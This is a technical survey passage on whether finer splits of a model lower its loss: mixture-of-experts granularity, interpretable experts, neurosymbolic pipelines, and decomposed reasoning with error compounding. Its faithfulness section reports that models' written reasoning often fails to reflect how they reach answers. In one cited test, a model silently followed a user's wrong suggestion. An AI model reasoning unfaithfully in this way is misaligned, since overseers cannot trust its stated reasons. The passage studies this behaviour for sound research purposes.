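Closing more than 99.5% of the attention connections raised the loss by at most about 0.05 nats. Closing the rest would force the model to predict from the current token alone, which would raise the loss much further. The loss must therefore stay nearly flat until almost all the connections are closed, then climb steeply somewhere in the last 0.5%.

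## Experts and modules: when finer parts lower the loss

Mixture-of-experts models leave out whole blocks of weights on each token, rather than single connections. Their experts take the place of a transformer's feed-forward block, and the layer works in three steps:

1. A router, usually a single matrix, reads the token's activations x and gives every expert a score.
2. The layer keeps the few experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights gᵢ.
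3. Each chosen expert Eᵢ processes x, and the layer outputs the weighted sum Σ gᵢEᵢ(x).

If the router gives expert 12 a weight of 0.7 and expert 40 a weight of 0.3, the output is 0.7E₁₂(x) + 0.3E₄₀(x), and the other experts are not run on that token. Engineers adopted this design for efficiency, but it is also the best-measured case in which splitting a model more finely lowers the loss.

### Smaller experts at the same active size

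Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied the size of the experts while keeping the number of weights used per token constant. They define expert granularity as

G = (neurons in a standard feed-forward block) / (neurons in one expert)

At G = 1, each expert is as large as a standard block and a token uses one of them. At G = 4, each expert has a quarter as many neurons and a token uses four on average. In the main experiments, the experts together held 64 times as many weights as a standard block, so the number of experts rose from 64 at G = 1 to 1,024 at G = 16.

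Splitting experts into smaller ones gives the router more combinations to choose from for each token. With 64 experts and one used per token, there are 64 options. Halving every expert gives 128 experts used two at a time, or 8,128 possible pairs. Halving them again gives 256 experts used four at a time, or about 175 million combinations.

Krajewski and colleagues ran over 100 experiments, with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters, 16 to 130 billion tokens of text, and G from 1 to 16. They fitted the formula

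L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

where N is the total number of parameters (leaving out the tables that convert tokens to activations and back) and D is the number of training tokens. The constants are c = 0.47, g = 2.1, γ = 0.58, a = 18.1, α = 0.115, b = 30.8 and β = 0.147.

Only the term g/G^γ depends on granularity. Doubling G multiplies it by 2^−0.58, or 0.67, so each doubling lowers the loss by two-thirds as much as the one before. Under this formula, the first doubling achieves a third of the total reduction possible from finer experts, and going to G = 16 achieves 80%. In a smaller set of experiments, with 16 times the weights of a standard block instead of 64 times, γ was 0.986, so each doubling lowered the loss by only half as much as the one before.

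Krajewski and colleagues estimate that the best mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ operations matches a dense model trained with 20 times as many operations. At equal compute, then, splitting a model into experts lowers the loss, and finer splitting lowers it further.

### Whether there is a best size

The formula implies that finer experts are always better for a given amount of training text, but the router has to score every expert, and that work grows with G. Krajewski and colleagues estimate that in their main design, routing adds a fraction of about 12.4 × G/d to the rest of the training computation, where d is the model's width (the length of its list of activations). With d = 384, this is 26% at G = 8 and 52% at G = 16. When they trained a model of that width and timed it, G = 8 did best.

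Wider models can benefit from more experts, since routing adds only 5% at G = 16 when d = 4,096. The calculated optimum therefore rises from G = 8 at 100 million active parameters to 32 at 7 billion and 64 at 300 billion. These larger values are extrapolations, because the biggest model in the experiments had 85 million active parameters.

Very fine experts can also raise the loss itself. Krajewski and colleagues saw this at G = 64 in models with d = 256. The router in such a model has about 1.05 million weights per layer, twice the number of expert weights used for each token.

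Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, found a turning point much earlier. They ran 446 experiments with up to 20 active experts per token. Their formula includes the term

eG + f/G, with e = 0.158 and f = 7.24

Here G is the number of active experts, which equals Krajewski and colleagues' G if those experts together are as large as one standard block. The term is smallest when G is √(f/e), or 6.8 experts, regardless of model size. Above that the loss rises, even though the formula leaves out the time spent on routing.

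The table uses both formulas to give the change in loss, in nats, from each doubling. The model has 496 million parameters, a size all three sets of experiments covered. Each column heading is the number of expert weights the model stores divided by the number it uses on a token.

| Doubling of G | Krajewski and colleagues, 64 times | Krajewski and colleagues, 16 times | Zhao and colleagues, about 7 times |
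|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | −0.070 | −0.049 | −0.061 |
| 2 to 4 | −0.047 | −0.025 | −0.026 |
| 4 to 8 | −0.031 | −0.012 | −0.005 |
| 8 to 16 | −0.021 | −0.006 | +0.014 |

In every column, the coarsest experts are the worst choice, and most of the improvement comes by G = 8. The disagreement about the last row arises partly because the loss predicted by the first formula can only fall as G grows, while the loss predicted by the second must eventually rise. But Zhao and colleagues saw the rise in their data before they chose a formula that could fit it.

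Differences in training may explain why Krajewski and colleagues didn't see it. They let each expert choose its tokens, which guarantees every expert equal work, and added a normalisation step that they call crucial above G = 1. Zhao and colleagues used the more common method, in which each token goes to its highest-scoring experts and a penalty discourages imbalance. Their models also had fewer idle experts to choose from. Neither study tests these explanations.

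The answer makes little difference to accuracy. The rise of 0.014 nats is about the same size as the typical error of Krajewski and colleagues' fit (0.015). For nine large open models, Zhao and colleagues' formula predicts that any number of active experts from six to nine would give a loss within 0.001 nats of the best.

### Whether one expert does one job

Finer experts can lower the loss, but this helps interpretability only if a person can understand the experts. Two papers from April 2026 disagree about whether that is possible.

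In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested descriptions of hundreds of experts in three models. For each expert, they showed a language model the 20 passages in which the expert changed the residual stream most, and asked for a one-sentence description of what the expert does. A language model then used the description to separate ten test passages in which the expert was active from ten in which other experts were. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines the share of the right passages that the model found with the share of its choices that were right. That is a good result, though choosing all 20 test passages would score 0.67.

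The experts' jobs were often very narrow. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another continues lists of Iranian provinces and counties. Descriptions of the experts were most accurate for the model with the sparsest routing, which uses about 6% of its experts on each token.

Herbst and colleagues also searched 12 models for single neurons that detect one of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or an element of code. Neurons inside experts detected these concepts better than neurons in dense models, and OLMoE beat a dense model from the same family that had seven times as many active parameters. The test favours experts somewhat, because the researchers tested each expert's neurons only on tokens that the router had sent to that expert, then kept the best result from every expert in every layer.

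The team tested whether the descriptions capture cause and effect by writing new prompts from the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the described expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected next word. But OLMoE runs eight experts per token, so this result mostly confirms that a description predicts when the router will pick the expert.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that single experts mix unrelated uses and that the sequence of experts a token visits is the better unit to interpret. In one model, a colon took visibly different paths depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a data type in Python. In another, they grouped tokens that had the same top expert in each of nine successive layers, and one group contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages.

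A path is a far finer part than an expert. With 32 experts per layer, nine layers allow about 35 trillion paths, and the study had only 10 million tokens, so tokens that share an exact path are likely to be similar in some way. Comparing different kinds of group is more informative. Because the router is a matrix, Ye and colleagues could divide each token's activations exactly into a component that affects the choice of expert and a component that doesn't. Grouping tokens by either component gave interpretable groups at least 95% of the time. But ten tokens from a group based on the component that doesn't affect routing included 1.1 distinct tokens on average, compared with 4.3 for the component that does. The router seems to sort tokens by their role more than by their spelling.

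Both papers may be right, because they cover different activity. Herbst and colleagues describe an expert by its strongest contributions, while Ye and colleagues follow every token to its top expert, including tokens that the expert barely changes. Individual neurons, too, are easiest to interpret at their highest activations.

Some experts are designed to have no narrow job. Many models include a shared expert that processes every token, and Zhao and colleagues found that this lowers the loss. Because a shared expert is always on, we can't explain what it does by looking at when it switches on.

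### Experts designed to be interpretable

*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) tries to give each expert a single meaning by using 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so the model builds each expert by combining one of 512 first halves with one of 512 second halves (512 × 512 = 262,144).

Park and colleagues trained Monet and ordinary dense models on the same 100 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks for the better of Monet's two versions.

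| Parameters (dense, Monet) | Dense model | Monet |
|---|---|---|
| 770 million, 850 million | 46.3% | 45.3% |
| 1.3 billion, 1.4 billion | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| 3.8 billion, 4.1 billion | 52.0% | 51.1% |

Monet's very fine split lowers accuracy by about one percentage point relative to a dense model, and by up to 1.7 points for the largest models when the prompt includes five solved examples. Ordinary mixture-of-experts models don't show this loss. Monet probably does because it computes all the halves for every token, since picking different ones for each token would be slow. It therefore saves no computation that could be used for a larger model.

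Deleting experts shows how separable they are. Park and colleagues trained a version of Monet on computer code and removed the experts that the router used mainly for one programming language. The model's success at writing programs in that language fell by 9 to 31 points, depending on the language, while its success in the other five fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points on average. When they used the same kind of rule to look for specialists in subjects such as biology and law, they found none in OLMoE.

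This is good evidence that groups of Monet's experts are separable, but weaker evidence about single experts. Each half of an expert is shared by 512 experts, so changing one expert's weights changes many others. *Interpretable by Construction*, a forum post about a model that builds on Monet, concedes that the model's tiny experts have not yet been shown to have single meanings. A comment on the post points out that training could make one expert stand for dogs and another for cats, while both together stand for birds. Someone who had labelled each expert separately would then misinterpret the pair whenever it stood for birds. The large number of combinations helps fine experts lower the loss, but it also creates more room for codes like this.

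In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested several designs on chess, where the right concepts are known because the position of every piece is known. They trained small models with the same number of active parameters to predict the next character in game records. Coverage measures how well the best single feature detects each fact about the board, and reconstruction measures how well the features together recover the board. PEER is an earlier design in which every expert is a single neuron, and MoE-X is their own design.

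| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, better version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of 8 experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X, 8 experts | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The losses were nearly identical, but by these measures the models with the finest experts were less interpretable than the dense model, while those with eight large experts were more interpretable. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet and PEER do badly because their routers choose experts by combining shared components, so the experts can't act independently.

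MoE-X changes an ordinary mixture of experts in two ways. Its neurons output zero instead of small negative values, and its router favors the experts with the fewest predicted active neurons. The first change alone cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166 and raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829. Adding the second raised reconstruction only to 0.840. Most of MoE-X's advantage over an ordinary mixture therefore came from sparsity inside the experts, with the number of experts unchanged.

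The comparison with the dense model is harder to interpret. The eight experts contain four times as many neurons as the dense model, so the coverage test has more candidates, and widening a dense model raised its coverage too. MoE-X also started from a trained dense model's weights, so its slightly lower loss may reflect extra training.

On web text, the small MoE-X's loss was 0.16 nats lower than the dense model's, but it used 180 million active parameters, compared with the dense model's 124 million. An ordinary mixture of experts is the better baseline for measuring how making experts interpretable affects loss. Compared with that baseline, MoE-X's loss was 0.06 nats higher at the small size and 0.04 nats lower at the medium size, so making the experts interpretable did not consistently raise the loss. The small MoE-X's neurons were about as easy to describe as the features of a sparse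 autoencoder fitted to one layer of the dense model. Substituting that autoencoder into the dense model raised its loss by 0.33 nats.

### Modules given and modules learned

A router has to learn how to divide the work, but a designer who already knows the sub-tasks can assign a module to each. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) compared the two approaches on artificial data generated from known rules. Modules given the correct division did better than modules that had to learn it through end-to-end training. The latter generally specialised less well than they could have.

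This can happen in the earlier task of predicting how far numbers between −1 and 1 are from zero. If the designer assigns one line to negative numbers and another to positive ones, training only has to fit the two lines. But if a router must learn the assignment and starts by sending every number to the first line, the second line gets no examples and never improves, so training doesn't shift the router toward it. The error stays at 0.083, the lowest a single line can reach.

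Penalties for uneven use, which most mixture-of-experts models need, prevent this collapse but don't ensure the right division. The router could still send numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 to one line and the rest to the other. The best lines are then flat, at 0.25 and 0.75, and the error is 0.021. Each line receives an equal share of the numbers and fits every number it receives better than the other line would, so no small change to either the router or the lines would reduce the error. A person could easily describe what each module handles ("near zero" and "far from zero"), but the correct division would remove the error.

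In this example the number of modules is right and the interface loses no information, so the drop in accuracy comes entirely from having to search for a way to divide the task. A designer who knows the sub-tasks can avoid that drop by specifying them. Nobody has a list of sub-tasks for ordinary language, and the evidence from OLMoE suggests that a router trained without one won't divide the work by school subject.

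## Neurosymbolic systems: the step from perception to symbols

A designer who knows the sub-tasks of a problem may also know the exact rule for combining their results. In a neurosymbolic system, that rule is a program, which derives the answer only from the symbols that a neural network outputs, such as "the first digit is 3". Running the program adds no errors, so a wrong answer means that the network output a wrong symbol, that the symbols left out information needed to answer the question, or that the program was wrong. Program errors matter most in systems where a second network writes a new program for every question, because that step is a second interface.

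### Learning to read digits from sums

The standard test is to add two handwritten numbers. Training examples give the sum but not the digits. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, introduced a logic programming language that can train a network from this information. For one-digit numbers, the network gives each image a probability for each of the ten digits, and the program adds up every pair of digits that produces the sum s:

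P(sum = s) = Σ p₁(a) × p₂(s − a)

Training adjusts the network to make the correct sum more probable. Suppose the correct sum is 8, and the network gives the first image a 60% chance of being a 3 and a 40% chance of being an 8. It gives the second image a 90% chance of being a 5 and a 10% chance of being a 6. Only 3 + 5 makes 8, so the correct sum has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. Raising the probability of the 3 raises the probability of the sum, so training pushes the network to read the first image as a 3, even though nobody has labelled that image.

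The program also makes the task easier to learn, because DeepProbLog's network only has to recognise ten digits, while an ordinary network has to learn the answer for 100 pairs of digits. According to *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate than the ordinary network, although the gap was moderate with 30,000 training examples. In *NeSyCat Torch* (2026), a network trained only on sums read about 97% of digits correctly.

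Joint training can teach a concept bottleneck's label predictor to allow for misread concepts, but it can't teach a fixed addition rule to allow for misread symbols. If the system reads a 3 as a 5, the sum is wrong by 2 unless another error cancels it.

### Accuracy as the numbers get longer

Two N-digit numbers contain 2N digits. At 99% accuracy per digit, with independent errors, the network reads all of them correctly with probability 0.99²ᴺ. Choi, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2025), in *CTSketch*, compared this prediction with several successors of DeepProbLog, including their own:

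| Digits per number (N) | Predicted at 99% per digit | A-NeSI | DeepSoftLog | CTSketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 97.4% | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 96.1% | 96.0% | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| 4 | 92.3% | 92.1% | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| 15 | 74.0% | 76.8% | 77.1% | 74.8% |
| 100 | 13.4% | failed to run | 25.6% | 23.5% |

CTSketch's results correspond to reading between 99.0% and 99.3% of digits correctly at every length. The gap at N = 100 looks large because a small difference per digit compounds over 200 digits, and that test contained only 50 sums.

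All of this loss comes from the first interface. Longer numbers add more symbols side by side, all of which must be right, but no further interfaces. They also make the task longer, so the table doesn't show the effect of dividing one task more finely.

Computing time limited DeepProbLog. With 2N digits there are 10²ᴺ possible combinations, or 100 million at N = 4. *NeSyCat Torch* lists an accuracy of 95.2% for DeepProbLog at N = 2 and a timeout at N = 4. DeepProbLog's successors avoid the full calculation. A-NeSI trains another network to estimate the result, while CTSketch divides a large program into small ones and stores a compressed table of each one's answers.

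*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) keeps the calculation exact but skips combinations that can't affect the result. If the last digits are 3 and 4 and the sum must end in 8, the method discards every combination containing that pair in one step. After a short training run, it was 91.0% accurate at N = 2 and 83.2% at N = 4. An approximate version reached 72.3% at N = 8, though its runs varied widely. These figures all correspond to reading about 98% of digits correctly. At N = 4, the nine-point gap between this result and CTSketch's therefore comes from a difference of just over one point in digit accuracy.

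### Exact and learned reasoning compared

These systems all use an exact program, so their results can't show how much accuracy a less reliable reasoning step would lose. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* with a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input. The pictures showed two handwritten numbers to add, in versions with 3, 5 and 7 digits.

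| System | 3 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.9% |
| Same, after training on 3-digit sums | 79.7% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Model reads the numbers, a language model adds them | 50.2% | 46.2% | 30.7% |
| Model reads the numbers, a program adds them | 54.6% | 57.8% | 52.1% |
| Same, after training to read 3-digit pictures | 86.5% | 68.3% | 53.1% |

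With the program, final accuracy was nearly identical to the accuracy of reading the numbers, so almost all the loss arose at the first interface. Because the language model received equally accurate readings, its addition errors lowered accuracy by a further 4 points with 3 digits, 12 with 5 and 21 with 7.

The split system was more accurate than the undivided model. Training the undivided model on 3-digit sums improved its accuracy only on 3-digit sums, which suggests that it didn't learn to add. Training it to read digits helped at every length, though by only one point on 7-digit sums. That comparison slightly favours the split system, which learned from labelled digits, while the undivided model learned only from answers.

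Misreadings matter less when the answer depends on few of the symbols. In another task, the system had to say whether all objects of the same shape had the same colour. With seven objects, its recognition accuracy was 62%, but it gave the right answer 92% of the time.

The undivided baseline can also fail completely. Valentin and colleagues tested whether a system could tell if a grid of handwritten digits was a valid Sudoku. An ordinary image network was about 51% accurate on both 4 × 4 and 9 × 9 grids, barely better than guessing. Their system, which was given the rules, reached 91% on the small grids and 76% on the large ones. For the large grids, it started with a network already trained to read digits. The rules improved accuracy far more than misread digits reduced it.

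### A closed world of simple objects

Digits are an easy case because ten symbols cover everything the task needs. CLEVR extends this to scenes. It consists of computer-generated pictures of simple solids and questions about them, such as how many red cubes are behind a metal sphere. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, answered these questions in three steps:

1. One network finds the objects and fills in a table with each object's shape, size, colour, material and position.
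2. Another network translates the question into a program, such as "select the metal sphere, find what is behind it, keep the red cubes, count them".
3. An ordinary computer program carries out these operations on the table.

The system answered 99.8% of questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people. Using a full scene table therefore reduced accuracy very little, if at all, here, because the objects have only three shapes, two materials and eight colours, so the table omits little.

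The question network began training on a small set of programs written out for it. The system's accuracy was 99.8% with 270 of these programs, 89.5% with 180 and 74.4% with 90. The pictures were the same each time, so the loss came from the second interface.

The first interface failed when Yi and colleagues changed which colours went with which shapes. Accuracy fell to 63.9%, below the 78.8% of FiLM, a standard network with no symbolic steps. The network that filled in the table had learned to recognise shapes partly by their colour. Giving it only greyscale pictures for judging shape restored accuracy to 98.4%.

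Accuracy was also much lower, at 67.8%, when people wrote the questions in their own words. The pictures were still ordinary CLEVR pictures, so nearly all of this loss must come from errors in translating the questions or from questions that the available operations can't express. On Minecraft scenes, by contrast, most errors came from objects largely hidden behind others.

### Real photographs and programs written on demand

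No fixed table covers everything a person might ask about a photograph. Neural module networks don't need one, because they give each operation, such as finding or comparing, its own small neural network and connect these networks in an order that suits the question. On CLEVR, an early version listed by Yi and colleagues reached 83.7% accuracy and a later one 96.9%, while FiLM reached 97.6%. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun, 2023) describes the results of such trained modular systems on visual reasoning as "middling".

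ViperGPT (2023) doesn't need to train its modules together. For each question, a language model writes a Python program that calls existing vision models to find objects or check their properties. One of these is BLIP-2, an end-to-end model that can answer questions about photographs on its own. ViperGPT's published scores on two benchmarks were on average 8.7 points higher than BLIP-2's.

Khandelwal and colleagues found that this advantage came from choosing different modules for each benchmark. When they gave ViperGPT the same full set every time, it scored 0.8 points below BLIP-2. They then repeated the comparison on four benchmarks, using a language model to judge whether each answer matched the correct one:

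| System | General questions | Multi-part questions | Outside knowledge | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone | 64.8% | 51.1% | 59.5% | 63.5% |
| ViperGPT, all modules | 63.9% | 52.6% | 57.1% | 61.7% |
| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 55.0% | 46.9% | 49.6% | 44.9% |

With all modules, the split lowers accuracy by about one point on average. But a program can bypass the split by passing the whole question to BLIP-2 and returning its answer. Without BLIP-2, ViperGPT averages 49.1%, 10.6 points below BLIP-2 alone. That gap is closer to the loss from a real division into parts, but it is probably an overestimate, because removing BLIP-2 also removes the only module that can describe a picture in words.

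Some of the loss comes from writing programs, which sometimes crash. Between 1% and 4% of ViperGPT's programs crashed on these benchmarks, compared with 12% and 18% on two multiple-choice tests that were less like the tasks it was designed for. Khandelwal and colleagues also split questions without programs, using a language model to generate simpler questions in plain English for BLIP-2 to answer. On the multiple-choice tests, this method scored 63.0% and 64.6%, compared with 58.9% and 47.7% for programs that could call only BLIP-2. On three of the benchmarks with free-form answers, its accuracy was about 92% of the programs' accuracy. Splitting a question can therefore help even without an exact rule for combining the answers.

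Training reduces errors in writing programs. In *Visual Set Program Synthesizer* (2026), a system trained to write programs for questions about sets of objects matched the reference program exactly 95.1% of the time. Systems given only a few examples in the prompt, including ViperGPT, did much worse.

Newer studies also separate errors in perception from errors in reasoning. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) tested models on visual puzzles, either in one stage or in two, where the model first described the picture and then reasoned from the description. On one set of puzzles, perception accounted for 38 of 44 errors with one stage and 22 of 37 with two. The other errors rose from 6 to 15, since a model can still reason incorrectly about a puzzle it now perceives correctly. Better perception therefore shifts some of the loss to the reasoning step.

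Perception loses more accuracy in some models, and reasoning loses more in others. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tested 16 vision-language models on learning a visual concept from a few examples. The researchers either gave a model the true attributes of each picture, to correct its perception, or passed its own readings to a perfect solver, to correct its reasoning. Reasoning was the larger problem for most of the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 models. The strongest Gemma 4 model scored 84.9% with correct attributes and 79.3% with perfect reasoning, so perception limited it more. An exact program would most help the models limited by reasoning, and the remaining loss would come from perception.

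### Right answers from wrong symbols

All these comparisons assume that the symbols have the meanings their names suggest. Marconato and colleagues (2023) showed in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* that a system can reach the right answers using symbols with other meanings, which they call a reasoning shortcut. If wrong symbols lead to the same answers, training on answers alone can't prevent such shortcuts in any kind of neurosymbolic system.

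Suppose a network learns to read digits from only three sums: 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6 and 3 + 5 = 8. It could read every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2, every 4 as a 3 and every 5 as a 6. All three sums would still come out right, although every digit is wrong:

| Training sum | What the network reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 3 + 2 | 5 |
| 2 + 4 | 3 + 3 | 6 |
| 3 + 5 | 2 + 6 | 8 |

The final accuracy is 100% and the symbol accuracy is 0%. The error appears only on a new sum such as 2 + 5, which the system would answer with 9. The shortcut works because every training sum pairs a digit the network reads one too high with a digit it reads one too low. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts in general to symmetries of this kind. Adding 2 + 2 = 4 to the training data would remove this shortcut by forcing the network to read a 2 correctly,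 and the other digits would then follow. The standard addition task includes such sums, which helps explain why networks trained on it do learn the digits.

Rounding symbols to definite values limits leakage but does not help here, because the wrong digits in the example are already definite. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that, in general, the answers alone are not enough to identify the correct concepts.

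Choi and colleagues found that systems with similar final accuracy can differ widely in how accurately they read the symbols. They trained systems to add 1,024 single digits, again from the sum alone. CTSketch gave the exact sum 2.7% of the time and A-NeSI 1.2%, but CTSketch read 93.7% of the digits correctly and A-NeSI only 17.9%. Even CTSketch misread about 65 digits in a typical sum, so its few exact answers must have come from errors that cancelled.

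*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker et al., 2025) found wrong symbols in more realistic tasks. The study compared a network trained through the program with Gemini, a Google model that was asked directly for the symbols. In cases where only the trained system gave the right answer, its symbols were correct 0% of the time for questions about family relationships, 14% for CLEVR and 16% for identifying leaves.

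In one family story, Gemini extracted the relationships correctly, but the program's rules were too limited to derive the answer. The trained network incorrectly labeled Benjamin as Timothy's son, which happened to lead the program to the right answer. The network had learned to change the symbols in a way that masked the program's limits.

For leaves, the program identifies the species from the edge, shape and texture. People who looked at the photographs disagreed with the trained network's description of the edge in 59% of the selected cases and of the shape in 60%. They hardly agreed with one another about texture, so some of these features may not be visible in them. The best trained system was 31 points more accurate than the best prompted one on this task. If the 16% figure is representative, most of that advantage came from wrong symbols, and identifying leaves from correct descriptions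 of these three features loses much more accuracy than it appears from the trained system's score.

Stein and colleagues selected cases where Gemini had failed, which are likely to be unusually hard or ambiguous, so these percentages don't describe the trained systems' answers as a whole. Measuring the first interface properly requires checking the symbols against labels. Where labels are scarce, the same symbols can be tested in a different program. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) points out that correct concepts carry over to new tasks that use them, while those learned through a shortcut may not.

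## Reasoning cut into separate steps: whether errors multiply

Few questions come with an exact program for answering them, but a language model can reason in written steps that a person can check one at a time. Each step depends on the ones before it, so if each of n steps independently succeeds with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ. Splitting the reasoning into more steps therefore lowers accuracy unless the smaller steps are more reliable or someone catches their errors.

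### Three ways to cut the reasoning

Suppose the question is whether the Eiffel Tower is older than the Brooklyn Bridge. A model can work on it in three ways:

1. In free-form reasoning, also called chain of thought, it writes continuous text and then answers.
2. With sub-questions in one context, it writes "When was the Eiffel Tower finished?", answers that, and moves on to the bridge. The original question and all earlier text stay in its input.
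3. With separate contexts, a new call to the model answers each sub-question without the original question. A final call receives the original question and the list of sub-answers.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues compared the three in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), using 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model. They also measured faithfulness, which is how closely the written reasoning reflects the way the model reached its answer. In one test, they planted a mistake in a step, let the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning, so any drop in accuracy was a sign of unfaithfulness.

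| | Free-form | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Answering directly, with the same example questions in the prompt, gave 79.7% accuracy, so all three methods helped on average. Dividing the reasoning into sub-questions lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, which could be chance. Separating the contexts lowered it by another 3.8 points, so nearly all of the loss came from isolating the steps. Some sub-questions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes repeated them instead of rewording them. On elementary science questions, accuracy was 85.7% with separate contexts, below the 88.0% for direct answers.

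When the reasoning was free-form, nine in ten of the planted mistakes left the answer intact, probably in part because the answer didn't depend much on the text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes such cases as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the written steps. Narrowing this side channel makes the steps a better explanation of the answer, but it also makes the answer more vulnerable to errors in them.

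Many newer models seem to rely on the shortcut. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether 16 frontier models needed their written steps. Most general-purpose models scored below 18% for necessity. Claude Opus scored no more than 15% on any of the six tasks, with accuracies of 86% to 96%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was trained to reason at length, scored 54% for necessity on school mathematics. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier test in which reasoning models were also much more faithful than others, though that test used only one kind of misleading hint. These results concern free-form reasoning, so we can't tell from them whether separate contexts would still lower a current model's accuracy by four points.

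### Whether one error causes the next

In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, accuracy per step fell as the task went on. The growing length of the text or the errors already in it could have caused the decline. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so an old error didn't count twice.

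Both explanations were partly right. With a flawless history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. In models with more than 200 billion parameters, the drop with a flawless history almost disappeared, but the drop from planted errors remained. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

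Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers when they had no total to maintain, so the individual operations were not the difficulty. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) likewise found that extra text in the context harmed a running counter far more than the processing of each item. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped in the running-sum task, because the next addition requires only the latest total.

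Writing out steps also let models complete much longer tasks. Without written reasoning, even the largest models could not reliably add more than about six numbers. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one response at least 80% of the time. If errors were independent, that would mean about 99.99% accuracy per number.

Newer models still have related problems. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that wrong answers in the context can mislead models even on problems they would otherwise answer confidently. With two wrong answers in the context, GPT-4.1's accuracy on a problem was barely correlated (0.13) with its accuracy without them. The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their successes were more stable. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. On 13-step sequences, GPT-6 Astra scored roughly a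 fifth of what it scored on short ones, although longer scenes may be harder in other ways.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into single moves, the smallest possible steps. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Their 20-disk version takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, handled one move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the previous move and the positions of the disks, and the model returned the next move and the new positions.

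The system repeats each call until one answer has k more votes than any other. If a correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At 99% accuracy per move, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million. That gives only a 34% chance of completing the puzzle without an error. A lead of four raises the chance to 99%. Each additional vote in the lead divides the error rate by 99, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

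For a task of s moves, with m moves in each call, the formulas become

success = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)^(−s/m)

expense ≈ c × s × k / (pᵐ⁻¹(2p − 1))

where c is the price of generating one move. The expense grows exponentially with m because two responses count as votes for the same answer only if all their moves match. At 99% accuracy per move, a response of 1,000 moves is entirely correct about once in 23,000 attempts.

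The table applies these formulas to the 20-disk puzzle with a target success rate of 95%. It sets the expense of one move per call to 1 in each column.

| Moves per call | Expense at 99% accuracy per move | Expense at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 17,000 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | – | 15,000 |

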